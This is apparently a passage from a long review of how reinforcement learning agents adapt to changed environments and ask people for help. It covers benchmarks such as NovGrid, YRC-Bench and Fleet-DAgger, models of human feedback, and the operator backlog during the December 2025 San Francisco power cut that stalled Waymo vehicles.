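The third, WorldCloner, is Balloch's own method. It combines PPO with a list of explicit rules, such as "unlocking the door while carrying the yellow key opens it". Once the agent has mastered the task, it stops learning and only checks its rules. If a rule fails twice in a row, learning resumes. WorldCloner then corrects the rule and uses it to simulate further attempts, which it mixes with real ones in a ratio of 40 to 60.

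The table shows how many steps in the changed environment each agent needed to reach 95% of its final performance:

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

A model of the environment helped when the old solution stopped working. DreamerV2 recovered from the key change in about a quarter of the steps PPO needed, and WorldCloner in under half. But DreamerV2 used much more computation, updating its policy about 382 million times after the change, compared with 1.6 million times for WorldCloner.

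When lava became safe, the old route to the goal still worked, but crossing the lava shortened it from about 18 steps to six, judging by the rewards. DreamerV2 had not found this shortcut after 2.5 million steps. Its model still predicted that lava was deadly, so its imagined practice never taught it to cross. PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut because their behaviour still varied slightly, although both took more than 25,000 steps to react.

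An agent that succeeds every time has no obvious reason to ask for help, so a person who knew that the lava was safe would have to volunteer the information. NovGrid has no way to test how much this would help.

These figures are averages over three runs, and both model-based agents' results varied widely between runs after the key change and when the lava became deadly. WorldCloner's rules relied on ready-made descriptions of the grid, including each object's type and colour and whether a door was locked. A robot would have to extract these from camera images. Balloch acknowledges that describing complex continuous movement might take a very large number of rules.

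### Faster recovery, slower routes

In NovelGym, the agent gathers materials, trades, and crafts a pogo stick, a task that takes 13 stages even in simplified form. Unlike in NovGrid, a change can also give the agent new actions, and the agent's network expands to include them. Goel and colleagues built 12 changes and tested five of them on four agents, running each combination ten times.

Two of the agents continued to train with reinforcement learning after the change. The other two were hybrids that followed a symbolic plan and used reinforcement learning only when a step of the plan failed. One agent of each type also received a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. This bonus helped in some cases and slowed adaptation in others. The table compares the two agents without it:

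| Change | Steps to adapt: hybrid | Steps to adapt: learning only | Extra steps per task afterwards: hybrid | Extra steps per task afterwards: learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees can only be cut with an axe | 68,160 | 114,240 | 117 | 63 |
| The trader trades only from one square away | 96,480 | 350,880 | 123 | 89 |
| Fences surround the trees | 66,400 | 701,760 | 169 | 91 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 252,000 | 127,200 | 143 | 103 |

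The hybrid usually adapted faster because it had to relearn only the part of the plan that had failed. Goel and colleagues write that hybrids adapted faster to every change, but in their results the learning-only agent adapted to the fire twice as fast. The hybrid's solutions were also longer in all four cases, so it would be the better choice for a task the agent performs only a few times after the change, but could be worse if the agent performs the task for years.

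The fifth change added a chest containing all the ingredients. The hybrids never adapted to it because their old plan still worked. The other agents saved only about three steps per task. As with the safe lava, agents that could already do the task gained little from a helpful change they weren't told about.

Outside a simulator, a robot performing ten actions a second would still need almost two hours to learn about the fences with the hybrid method, and more than 19 hours with reinforcement learning alone. An owner might explain the fences in one sentence, but the benchmark does not measure how much time that would save.

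*NovelCraft* tests the earlier steps of noticing a novelty and working out what kind it is. Researchers usually test visual novelty detectors on pictures of objects originally collected for classification. NovelCraft instead provides whole scenes, and only a few images from an episode with a novelty show the new object. A detector must therefore find small differences in a busy scene, as the CoinRun agent would have needed to do to notice the moved coin. But a good score on NovelCraft does not show that an agent would ask for help in time or know what to do next.

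### Simulated teachers who know the answer

B-Pref compares methods that learn from preference comparisons. Lee and colleagues simulated the teachers because testing many algorithms with real people would be too slow. They made the simulated teachers irrational in various ways to be more realistic, and measured how robust each method was to this irrationality as well as how well it performed.

*RIME* (2024), which develops a method for learning from noisy preferences, describes three scripted teachers of this type. An "oracle" always picks the clip with the higher true reward. A "mistake" teacher does the same but reverses its answer with a fixed probability. An "equal" teacher calls the comparison a tie if the difference in reward is smaller than

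$$\delta = \frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}}\,\epsilon$$

where $H$ is the length of the clip, $T$ the length of an episode, $R_{\text{avg}}$ the agent's current average return and $\epsilon$ a constant, here 0.1. If an agent earns 800 in an episode of 1,000 steps, a clip of 50 steps earns 40 on average, and the teacher ignores differences below 4. When the agent earned only 80 per episode, the threshold was 0.4. The teacher thus needs a larger difference to express a preference as the agent improves.

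All three teachers calculate their answers from the true reward, so a method can tolerate their mistakes and still fail with a person who does not understand the situation. A program judging clips of the household robot at a push latch could use the reward to identify the better clip. A person who had never seen such a latch might repeatedly give the same wrong answer, which is harder to average out than random errors.

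### What changes when real people give the labels

Yuan and colleagues collected labels from about 100 paid workers aged 18 to 45, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. Their platform supports five types of feedback:

- Workers can choose the better of two clips.
- They can compare clips on separate qualities, such as speed and step length.
- They can rate one clip as good, average or bad.
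- They can mark the important objects in an image.
- They can mark the important moments in a clip.

Most of the experiments used the first type. The researchers trained reward models on the workers' choices, used them to add rewards to existing recordings, and trained policies on those recordings. They compared the results with policies trained on scripted labels and on the original hand-designed reward. These are average results with relatively simple reward models:

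| Tasks and training algorithm | Designed reward | Scripted labels | Workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running, IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Simulated walking and running, TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| Simulated robot hand, IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Breakout (Atari), CQL | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Qbert (Atari), CQL | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Three driving tasks, IQL | 70% | 63% | 71% |

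IQL, TD3BC and CQL are algorithms that learn from recordings without further practice. Workers' labels sometimes worked as well as the designed reward or better, which is encouraging for tasks where a good reward is hard to write. But scripted labels were a poor guide to how a method would perform with real people. TD3BC did far better on walking tasks with scripted labels than with workers' labels, but the order reversed when a transformer replaced the simple reward model, with 71.8 for workers' labels and 63.3 for scripted ones. A ranking of methods based only on scripted labels may therefore not hold when people provide the labels.

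The workers also saw five examples with detailed explanations, and the researchers checked their answers against a small set labelled by experts and discarded labels below an accuracy threshold. On one driving task, these measures raised agreement with experts to 98%. Such checks require someone who already knows the right answers, and there may be no such person after a real change in the environment.

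The policies in the main experiments learned from fixed recordings, so these experiments did not test whether labels stayed useful as behaviour changed. Christiano and colleagues found that labels could lose their usefulness this way in Pong, where early comparisons alone were not enough.

Another experiment came closer to testing a changing goal. A simulated walker learned from comparisons of speed, step length, leg preference, torso height and how human its movement looked. After training, the researchers changed the desired speed and height every 200 steps, and the walker adjusted to match. However, it had trained on many combinations of these qualities and received each new target as a set of numbers. The test therefore shows that a policy can switch between known goals, but it doesn't show whether a policy can discover that its goal is wrong.

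In HIL-RM, people decide when to correct a robot during training, and a trained program chooses the corrective movements. People watch the robot pick up a cube, open a cabinet, arrange boxes or straighten a rope, and press a key to intervene. Using the program gives every method equally skilled corrections and makes results easier to reproduce. Sirius, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues compare with HIL-RM, also had people supply the movements, but covered only two tasks.

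To keep the amount of help similar, a person may start at most five takeovers per episode in the cube and cabinet tasks, ten in the rope task and 15 in the box task. This limits the number of takeovers but not their length. The programs are also unusually good at recovery, because once each had learned to succeed about half the time, the researchers added random errors to its movements so that it would practise correcting them. HIL-RM can therefore compare how methods use well-executed corrections to self-induced shift, but it cannot show what happens when the helper is clumsy or has never seen the cabinet before.

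### How YRC-Bench prepares an agent to use an expert

In YRC-Bench, the agent first masters a set of training tasks alone. It then faces changed tasks with an expert available, and a separate rule decides at every step which of them acts, so the agent can regain control after the expert has helped. The rule can use the current observation and the agent's internal calculations, but it has no information about how the expert makes decisions.

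The 19 environments come from three collections. In three MiniGrid tasks, the test grids are larger than the training grids. For example, the agent learns to open a door with a key on a 5×5 grid and is then tested on an 8×8 grid. In 11 Procgen video games, the agent trains on easy levels and is tested on hard ones, which have more complex terrain and more randomness. In five CLIPort tasks, a robot arm has to handle shapes and colours it did not see in training.

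The reward function stays the same throughout. Even the benchmark's version of CoinRun tests agents on harder levels instead of moving the coin, so it provides little evidence about goal misgeneralization.

Rules for requesting help usually have a setting to adjust, such as the confidence below which the agent asks. The difficulty is that the designer must choose this setting without access to the expert or the changed tasks. Danesh and colleagues solve this with a rehearsal:

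1. They train a weaker version of the agent. For MiniGrid and Procgen, it gets half as much training, and for CLIPort it learns from ten demonstrations instead of 100.
2. They put the weak agent on the original training tasks, which it handles badly.
3. The fully trained agent plays the expert, because it has mastered these tasks.
4. They try each candidate setting in this rehearsal and keep the one with the best score.
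5. In the real test, that setting decides when the fully trained agent should hand control to the real expert.

Ideally, the weak agent would score as low in rehearsal as the full agent does in the real test. If the full agent earns 10 on the training tasks and 3 on the changed ones, the weak agent should earn 3 in rehearsal. An exact match would take too much computation, so the researchers accept a weak agent that earns at most half of the full agent's training score and at most five times the full agent's score on the changed tasks. In this example, those limits are 5 and 15, so the weak agent can earn at most 5.

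The method therefore requires the designer to know roughly how badly the agent will do after the change. This is a demanding assumption for a change that nobody has foreseen, though Danesh and colleagues consider it minimal. They also left out environments where they could not build a suitable weak agent, and report that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of those. The 19 environments they kept are therefore likely to favour this way of choosing settings.

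### What the YRC-Bench results show

The researchers trained and tested more than 2,600 policies using 23 methods. Three methods followed fixed rules: always ask, never ask, or toss a fair coin at every step. A fourth asked at random with a probability chosen in rehearsal. Five used signals of the agent's confidence. Deep SVDD, which looks for unusual inputs, and reinforcement learning each came in seven versions that differed in what information they received. The reinforcement learning versions trained directly on the test tasks with the expert present, so the researchers used them to estimate what was possible rather than as methods to compare with the others.

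In YRC-Bench, no competing method had the highest average score in more than three of the 19 environments. Methods tuned in rehearsal did best in 14 environments, and a fixed rule did best in the other five. Asking for help at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Random requests had also been surprisingly effective in the earlier CoinRun help experiment, so this result is not limited to one game.

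The confidence signals did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments, whereas the best version of Deep SVDD had beaten them in the CoinRun experiment. The kind of change may explain this, since a harder jump can make an agent less certain of its action, while moving the coin did not. But Danesh and colleagues used Deep SVDD with default settings, and their appendix says the agent asks for help when the anomaly score is low, which would be backwards. If the software did this too, the comparison would be unfair to Deep SVDD.

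Simple methods came close to the best possible performance in three environments: the MiniGrid tasks with a locked door and with a gap in a lava wall, and Climber, a game of vertical ascent. The robot-arm tasks were much harder. The difference was smallest in packing pairs of objects into a box, where the best ordinary method scored 0.73 and the weakest policy trained on the test scored 0.83. In the other four tasks, even the weakest policy trained on the test led by 21% to 40%.

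To find the cause of such gaps, the researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time. Choosing settings in the real test instead of in rehearsal made little difference, except in CoinRun and the game Bossfight. Using reinforcement learning on the test tasks to produce the candidate policies substantially improved results in ten environments. The researchers conclude that current methods consider rules that are too simple, such as one threshold on one number.

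That is plausible, but besides being more complex, the new candidate rules had been trained on the changed tasks with the expert, an advantage no ordinary method could have. Some of the improvement may come from that training, so a more complex rule trained only on the old tasks might not match it. The results show that much better decisions about when to ask were possible, but not how an agent could learn to make them in advance.

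Among the rules trained on the test, those that received the raw observation usually did better than those that received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This pattern held in 15 environments, though the advantage was smaller in MiniGrid, where the observations are simple. It fits the CoinRun finding that an agent's internal features may leave out what has changed.

### What a test with people would require

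The experts in YRC-Bench are programs that either were trained on the changed tasks or follow hand-written rules for them. They respond immediately, and the thousandth request is no more of a burden than the first. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that real experts vary and have biases. A method that makes many short requests throughout an episode could do well with these programs but exhaust a human expert.

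YRC-Bench also does not let the agent learn from the help it receives during the test, so it may need the expert's help with the same obstacle again in the next episode. In NovGrid and NovelGym, agents can learn after the environment changes but cannot ask anyone about the change. None of the three benchmarks can therefore measure how much faster an agent recovers with help.

None of the benchmarks described here combines real people with a lasting change in the environment or goal. One could build such a test from existing parts. NovGrid would introduce the change, a person would supply the help, and YRC-Bench's scoring would subtract points for using it. The test would have to be much smaller than YRC-Bench, which runs 9,600 test episodes for each policy. At one minute per episode, that would take a person 160 hours. The same person also could not keep taking part, because after helping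 with the blue key once, they would already know the answer the next time.

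## How well can people help when the situation is new to them or affects many agents at once?

The expert in a benchmark usually knows the right answer and supervises one agent. In a real home, when a robot first encounters a push latch, its owner may never have used one either. If something changes for a thousand robots on the same day, they may all ask for help at once, even if each request is sensible.

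### The standard model of a person's choices

Most methods that learn from feedback assume that people choose better options more often, with random noise. The usual formula is a Boltzmann distribution, in which a person picks option $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R(j)}}$$

Here $R(i)$ is the option's true value to the person and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons.

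Random errors average out over many answers, but a robot can still misjudge how random the answers are. Suppose the open shelf is worth 1 more to the owner than the counter. She is tired, so her real $\beta$ is 1, but the robot assumes 3. She picks the shelf 73% of the time, and the robot concludes that the shelf is worth only 0.33 more. It ranks the two places correctly, but if the longer walk to the shelf lowers the reward by 0.5, it will leave the mug on the counter.

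Errors that all point the same way do more damage. Suppose the owner has never seen a push latch and thinks the door is stuck. She compares clips of the robot pulling harder with clips of it pushing, and prefers pulling in eight of ten comparisons. The robot starts with even odds between "pulling is better by 1" and "pushing is better by 1", and assumes $\beta = 1$. Each answer in favour of pulling multiplies the odds for pulling by $e$, about 2.7, and each answer against divides them by $e$. After ten answers the odds are $e^6$, or about 400 to 1. After 100 answers in the same proportion they are $e^{60}$ to 1. More feedback makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer, and if it asks only when it is uncertain, it will stop asking.

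### The case against the standard model

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. People differ in personality and in what they know. An expert may demonstrate a task almost perfectly, and a novice who can't might still judge the result well with a suitable interface. Context matters because a doctor may assess information from an AI system more carefully than someone using a phone assistant does. People also change during an interaction as they learn, tire or lose motivation. The fading praise that MacGlashan and colleagues measured is one example.

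The paper makes an argument and lists research questions, but reports no experiment. It cites other work to argue that current methods perform much worse when their assumptions about people are wrong, and notes that attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results. Lindner and El-Assady consider B-Pref's simulated mistakes a step forward, but object that its designers didn't base them on research into cognitive biases or on human data.

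Training on labels from real people instead of scripted ones can greatly hurt an agent's performance, and the effect is hard to predict. When Yuan and colleagues replaced scripted labels with workers' labels, one algorithm did much worse on walking tasks with one reward model but better with another.

Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that a more realistic model also makes learning harder. If the robot has to learn both what the owner wants and how she errs, her eight votes for pulling could mean either that pulling is better or that she is wrong about latches. The robot can't determine which is true from more votes, but it can from an attempt that opens the door. No such test exists for a question such as where the mugs belong, because the owner's wishes are the only standard.

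### Noticing a problem and taking over in time

A supervisor who would understand the situation still has to notice it. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research showing that people tire and cannot focus effectively on many robots at once. The two operators tested by Zhang and colleagues had only short videos of failures to review, yet they often disagreed with their own earlier judgement of when to step in.

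A person who takes over also needs time to understand the scene. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so it travels about 70 metres if a remote driver needs five seconds to work out what is happening. Each second of network delay adds another 14 metres. An inquiry by Senator Markey's office into seven American operators of automated vehicles found that this delay varied between companies, each of which evidently decides for itself how much is safe.

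Judging when an agent will fail gets harder as the agent improves. Suppose a robot fails in one of every 1,000 attempts, and its supervisor correctly classifies 95% of both failing and successful attempts. In 1,000 attempts she steps in about 51 times, and about 50 of those takeovers are unnecessary. If she steps in less readily, she will also miss more of the rare failures. An unfamiliar failure may not even look like a failure, as with the CoinRun agent, which ran and jumped just as skilfully when it was heading for the wrong goal.

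People can also give bad advice. All the companies in the Senate inquiry claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Senator Markey's office doubts this because of a federal investigation into an incident involving a Waymo robotaxi.

### How a few people can serve many robots

When robots outnumber supervisors, someone or something has to decide which robot gets help first. Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods for this, in which all robots share one policy:

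1. At every step, the program gives each robot a priority score.
2. A person who has started helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so that people don't keep switching.
3. Anyone who is free goes to the robot with the highest score that nobody is helping. A robot with a score of zero gets no help.
4. The shared policy trains on everything people have done so far, so a correction to one robot can improve all of them.

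Existing signals, such as disagreement among networks or the risk of failure, can supply the score. Hoque and colleagues also propose a new order of priority, in which robots that are stuck and need a reset come first, then uncertain robots, then those at risk of getting stuck. For an initial period, the program leaves stuck robots where they are, because the first policy is so poor that they would soon get stuck again and because people can use the time to record actions from which the whole fleet learns.

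To compare these rules, they define the return on human effort:

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\text{total reward of all robots}}{1 + H}\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of people, $N$ the number of robots and $H$ the total time people spend helping, which the experiments count in hundreds of steps. The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero when nobody helps. If ten people spend a total of 20,000 steps helping 100 robots that complete 5,000 tasks, then $H = 200$ and the score is $0.1 \times 5{,}000 / 201$, or about 2.5.

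In simulation, Hoque and colleagues assigned ten supervisors, all trained programs, to 100 robots for 10,000 steps. The robots were learning to walk on two legs, walk on four, or turn a cube in one hand. In all three cases, they completed the most tasks under the new order of priority, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. Its lead was smaller on the hand task, where it also needed more resets. Each result is an average of only three runs.

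In a test with four real robot arms pushing cubes and two people helping over the internet, the new rule led by only a small margin. One possible explanation, from Hoque and colleagues, is that a person may pick any of several equally good pushes, so a policy that learns from people can look uncertain in states where it needs no help. This explanation applies to human help in general.

The score is useful for comparing rules when the staff and fleet stay the same, but it is a poor guide to how many people to employ. In the example above, adding ten people who never help doubles $M$ and raises the score from 2.5 to 5. A fleet that completes 500 tasks with 1,000 steps of help scores 4.5, although it does a tenth of the work. Waiting robots affect the score only through the tasks they fail to complete, so it also doesn't measure any harm they cause to others.

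Hoque and colleagues say they also assume that all supervisors are equally skilled, understand every scene perfectly and switch between robots without delay, that the network never lags, and that the robots don't affect one another. Some later work limits human effort more directly, but only for a single robot. For example, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H's SPARQ method gives the agent a fixed budget of questions, but they leave coordination across several robots to future research.

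### When every agent asks at once

A fleet staffed for average demand has too few operators when many vehicles need help at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each requests help once every two hours, for one minute. That makes 500 minutes of work an hour, which keeps 8.3 operators busy on average. If the requests are independent, 15 operators are enough about 99% of the time.

Now something affects the whole fleet, and each vehicle asks every ten minutes. That makes 6,000 requests an hour and work for 100 operators. The exact number is about 91 if the ten minutes start only once a vehicle has its answer. With 15 operators on duty, the result is as follows:

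| | Ordinary day | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour if answers are immediate | 500 | 6,000 |
| Operators needed on average | 8.3 | About 100 |
| Vehicles waiting, with 15 operators | Almost none | 835 |
| Wait for an answer, with 15 operators | Seconds at most | About 56 minutes |

The last two figures assume that a vehicle stands still until it gets an answer. Fifteen operators answer 15 vehicles a minute, and each vehicle then drives for ten minutes, so only 150 are moving at any time. Another 15 are getting an answer, and the remaining 835 are waiting. After ten minutes, more than half of the fleet has already stopped.

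Even with better detection of unfamiliar situations, people can still receive many requests for help at once, because every agent in the affected area will ask more often if its warning signals work well.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's commercial driving system has many parts and is not a pure reinforcement learning agent, so the case is evidence about requests for help, not about how a policy learns from them.

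According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. The company introduced these checks out of caution when it first deployed its vehicles, and says they worked in smaller outages. On the day of the power cut, the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests for confirmation, more numerous than in earlier outages, created a backlog, and waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

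The fullest account is Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. Waymo reported that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. Some lights failed as early as noon, but this caused no notable problems for the vehicles. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

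Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, made by 829 vehicles. Several reports mistakenly described these as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

Besides causing traffic jams, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. The backlog in remote help in effect also delayed the people trying to clear the streets. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services.

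Waymo (2026) reported on its blog that about 70 remote agents were on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. If that many were working during the power cut and each request took a minute, they could have answered 4,200 requests an hour. The 829 vehicles would have used up this capacity by asking for help about once every 12 minutes, even if no vehicle in any other city needed help. Waymo has not published the actual request rate, but under these assumptions a local event could exhaust a shared team with only a few requests per vehicle each hour.

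Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed, while Waymo blames the backlog. If both happened, more staff would have helped only the vehicles that still had a connection. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

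### What Waymo and the regulators changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two changes to reduce the backlog. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces requests. In March, the company told a city hearing that it had also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But it would not say how long its vehicles had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

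Regulators have moved more slowly. The CPUC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles said they were looking into the incident, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), and the department was already drafting standards for remote drivers. In August, CPUC staff approved a Waymo filing on procedures that include rider safety during operational disruptions (CPUC, 2026). Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposes new rules on exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on the blackout. A state law passed before the incident addresses one failure by requiring operators, from July 2026, to let emergency services reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

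### Cautious fallback actions

One response to the capacity problem is for the agent to do something safe while it waits. The cautious fallback for Waymo's vehicles was to stay where they were. This is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but a stationary car at a junction can block an ambulance. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, argues that the vehicles could have pulled over without a mobile connection. That would be better than stopping at a junction, provided there is room to park.

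The fallback should also depend on how long help will take. In the earlier example of the misplaced mug, a 20-second question was worthwhile because guessing carried a 50% chance of an error that takes two minutes to fix. If the owner needs ten minutes to answer, the robot loses less time by guessing. An agent given the queue length could make this calculation, but only for mistakes that someone can undo. A wrong guess at a junction may cause a crash, so the vehicle needs a third option besides waiting and going.

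Robots can also get in one another's way, which the Fleet-DAgger model leaves out. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing a jam could mean moving particular vehicles first. A priority score based on each vehicle's own uncertainty would not identify those vehicles. It would also rank a car with high uncertainty on an empty street above one with low uncertainty in front of a fire station.

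### Shared answers

If many agents face the same question, one answer can work for all of them. Suppose the invented fleet meets 200 dark junctions and an operator checks each one every ten minutes. Those 1,200 checks an hour would take 20 operators instead of about 100. Waymo's blackout marking requires even fewer decisions, since one covers a whole region.

Sharing an operator's answer among vehicles makes errors less frequent, but each error affects more vehicles. If operators are wrong 1% of the time, they give about 60 wrong answers in 6,000 separate requests. With 1,200 shared checks they give about 12, each misleading five vehicles on average. The total number of misled vehicles stays the same, but several are more likely to make the same mistake at the same junction. Separate requests would also give a second operator the chance to notice the error. Sharing also requires the cases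 to be alike, and a police officer may be directing traffic at one dark junction but not at the next.

### Preparing people for rare events

Operators can practise situations they rarely meet at work. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has a specially trained team in the United States that responds to collisions and other emergencies. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants them to require backup remote operations.

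Practice helps operators answer correctly, but it doesn't shorten the queue much if there are 15 operators and enough work for 100. A company would also need an early warning and reserve staff it can call in quickly. The invented fleet normally makes about eight requests a minute, so a jump towards 100 would be obvious within a minute or two. Over half the fleet would be at a standstill after ten minutes, so the reserve staff would have to start almost immediately. In San Francisco, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service.

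Practicing for one emergency may not prepare people for the next. Waymo changed how its vehicles deal with blackouts, but they were again part of a gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor then called for statewide standards for both emergencies and major events. Companies know the date of a holiday in advance, unlike that of a power cut, so they can bring in extra operators and keep their vehicles away from the crowds.
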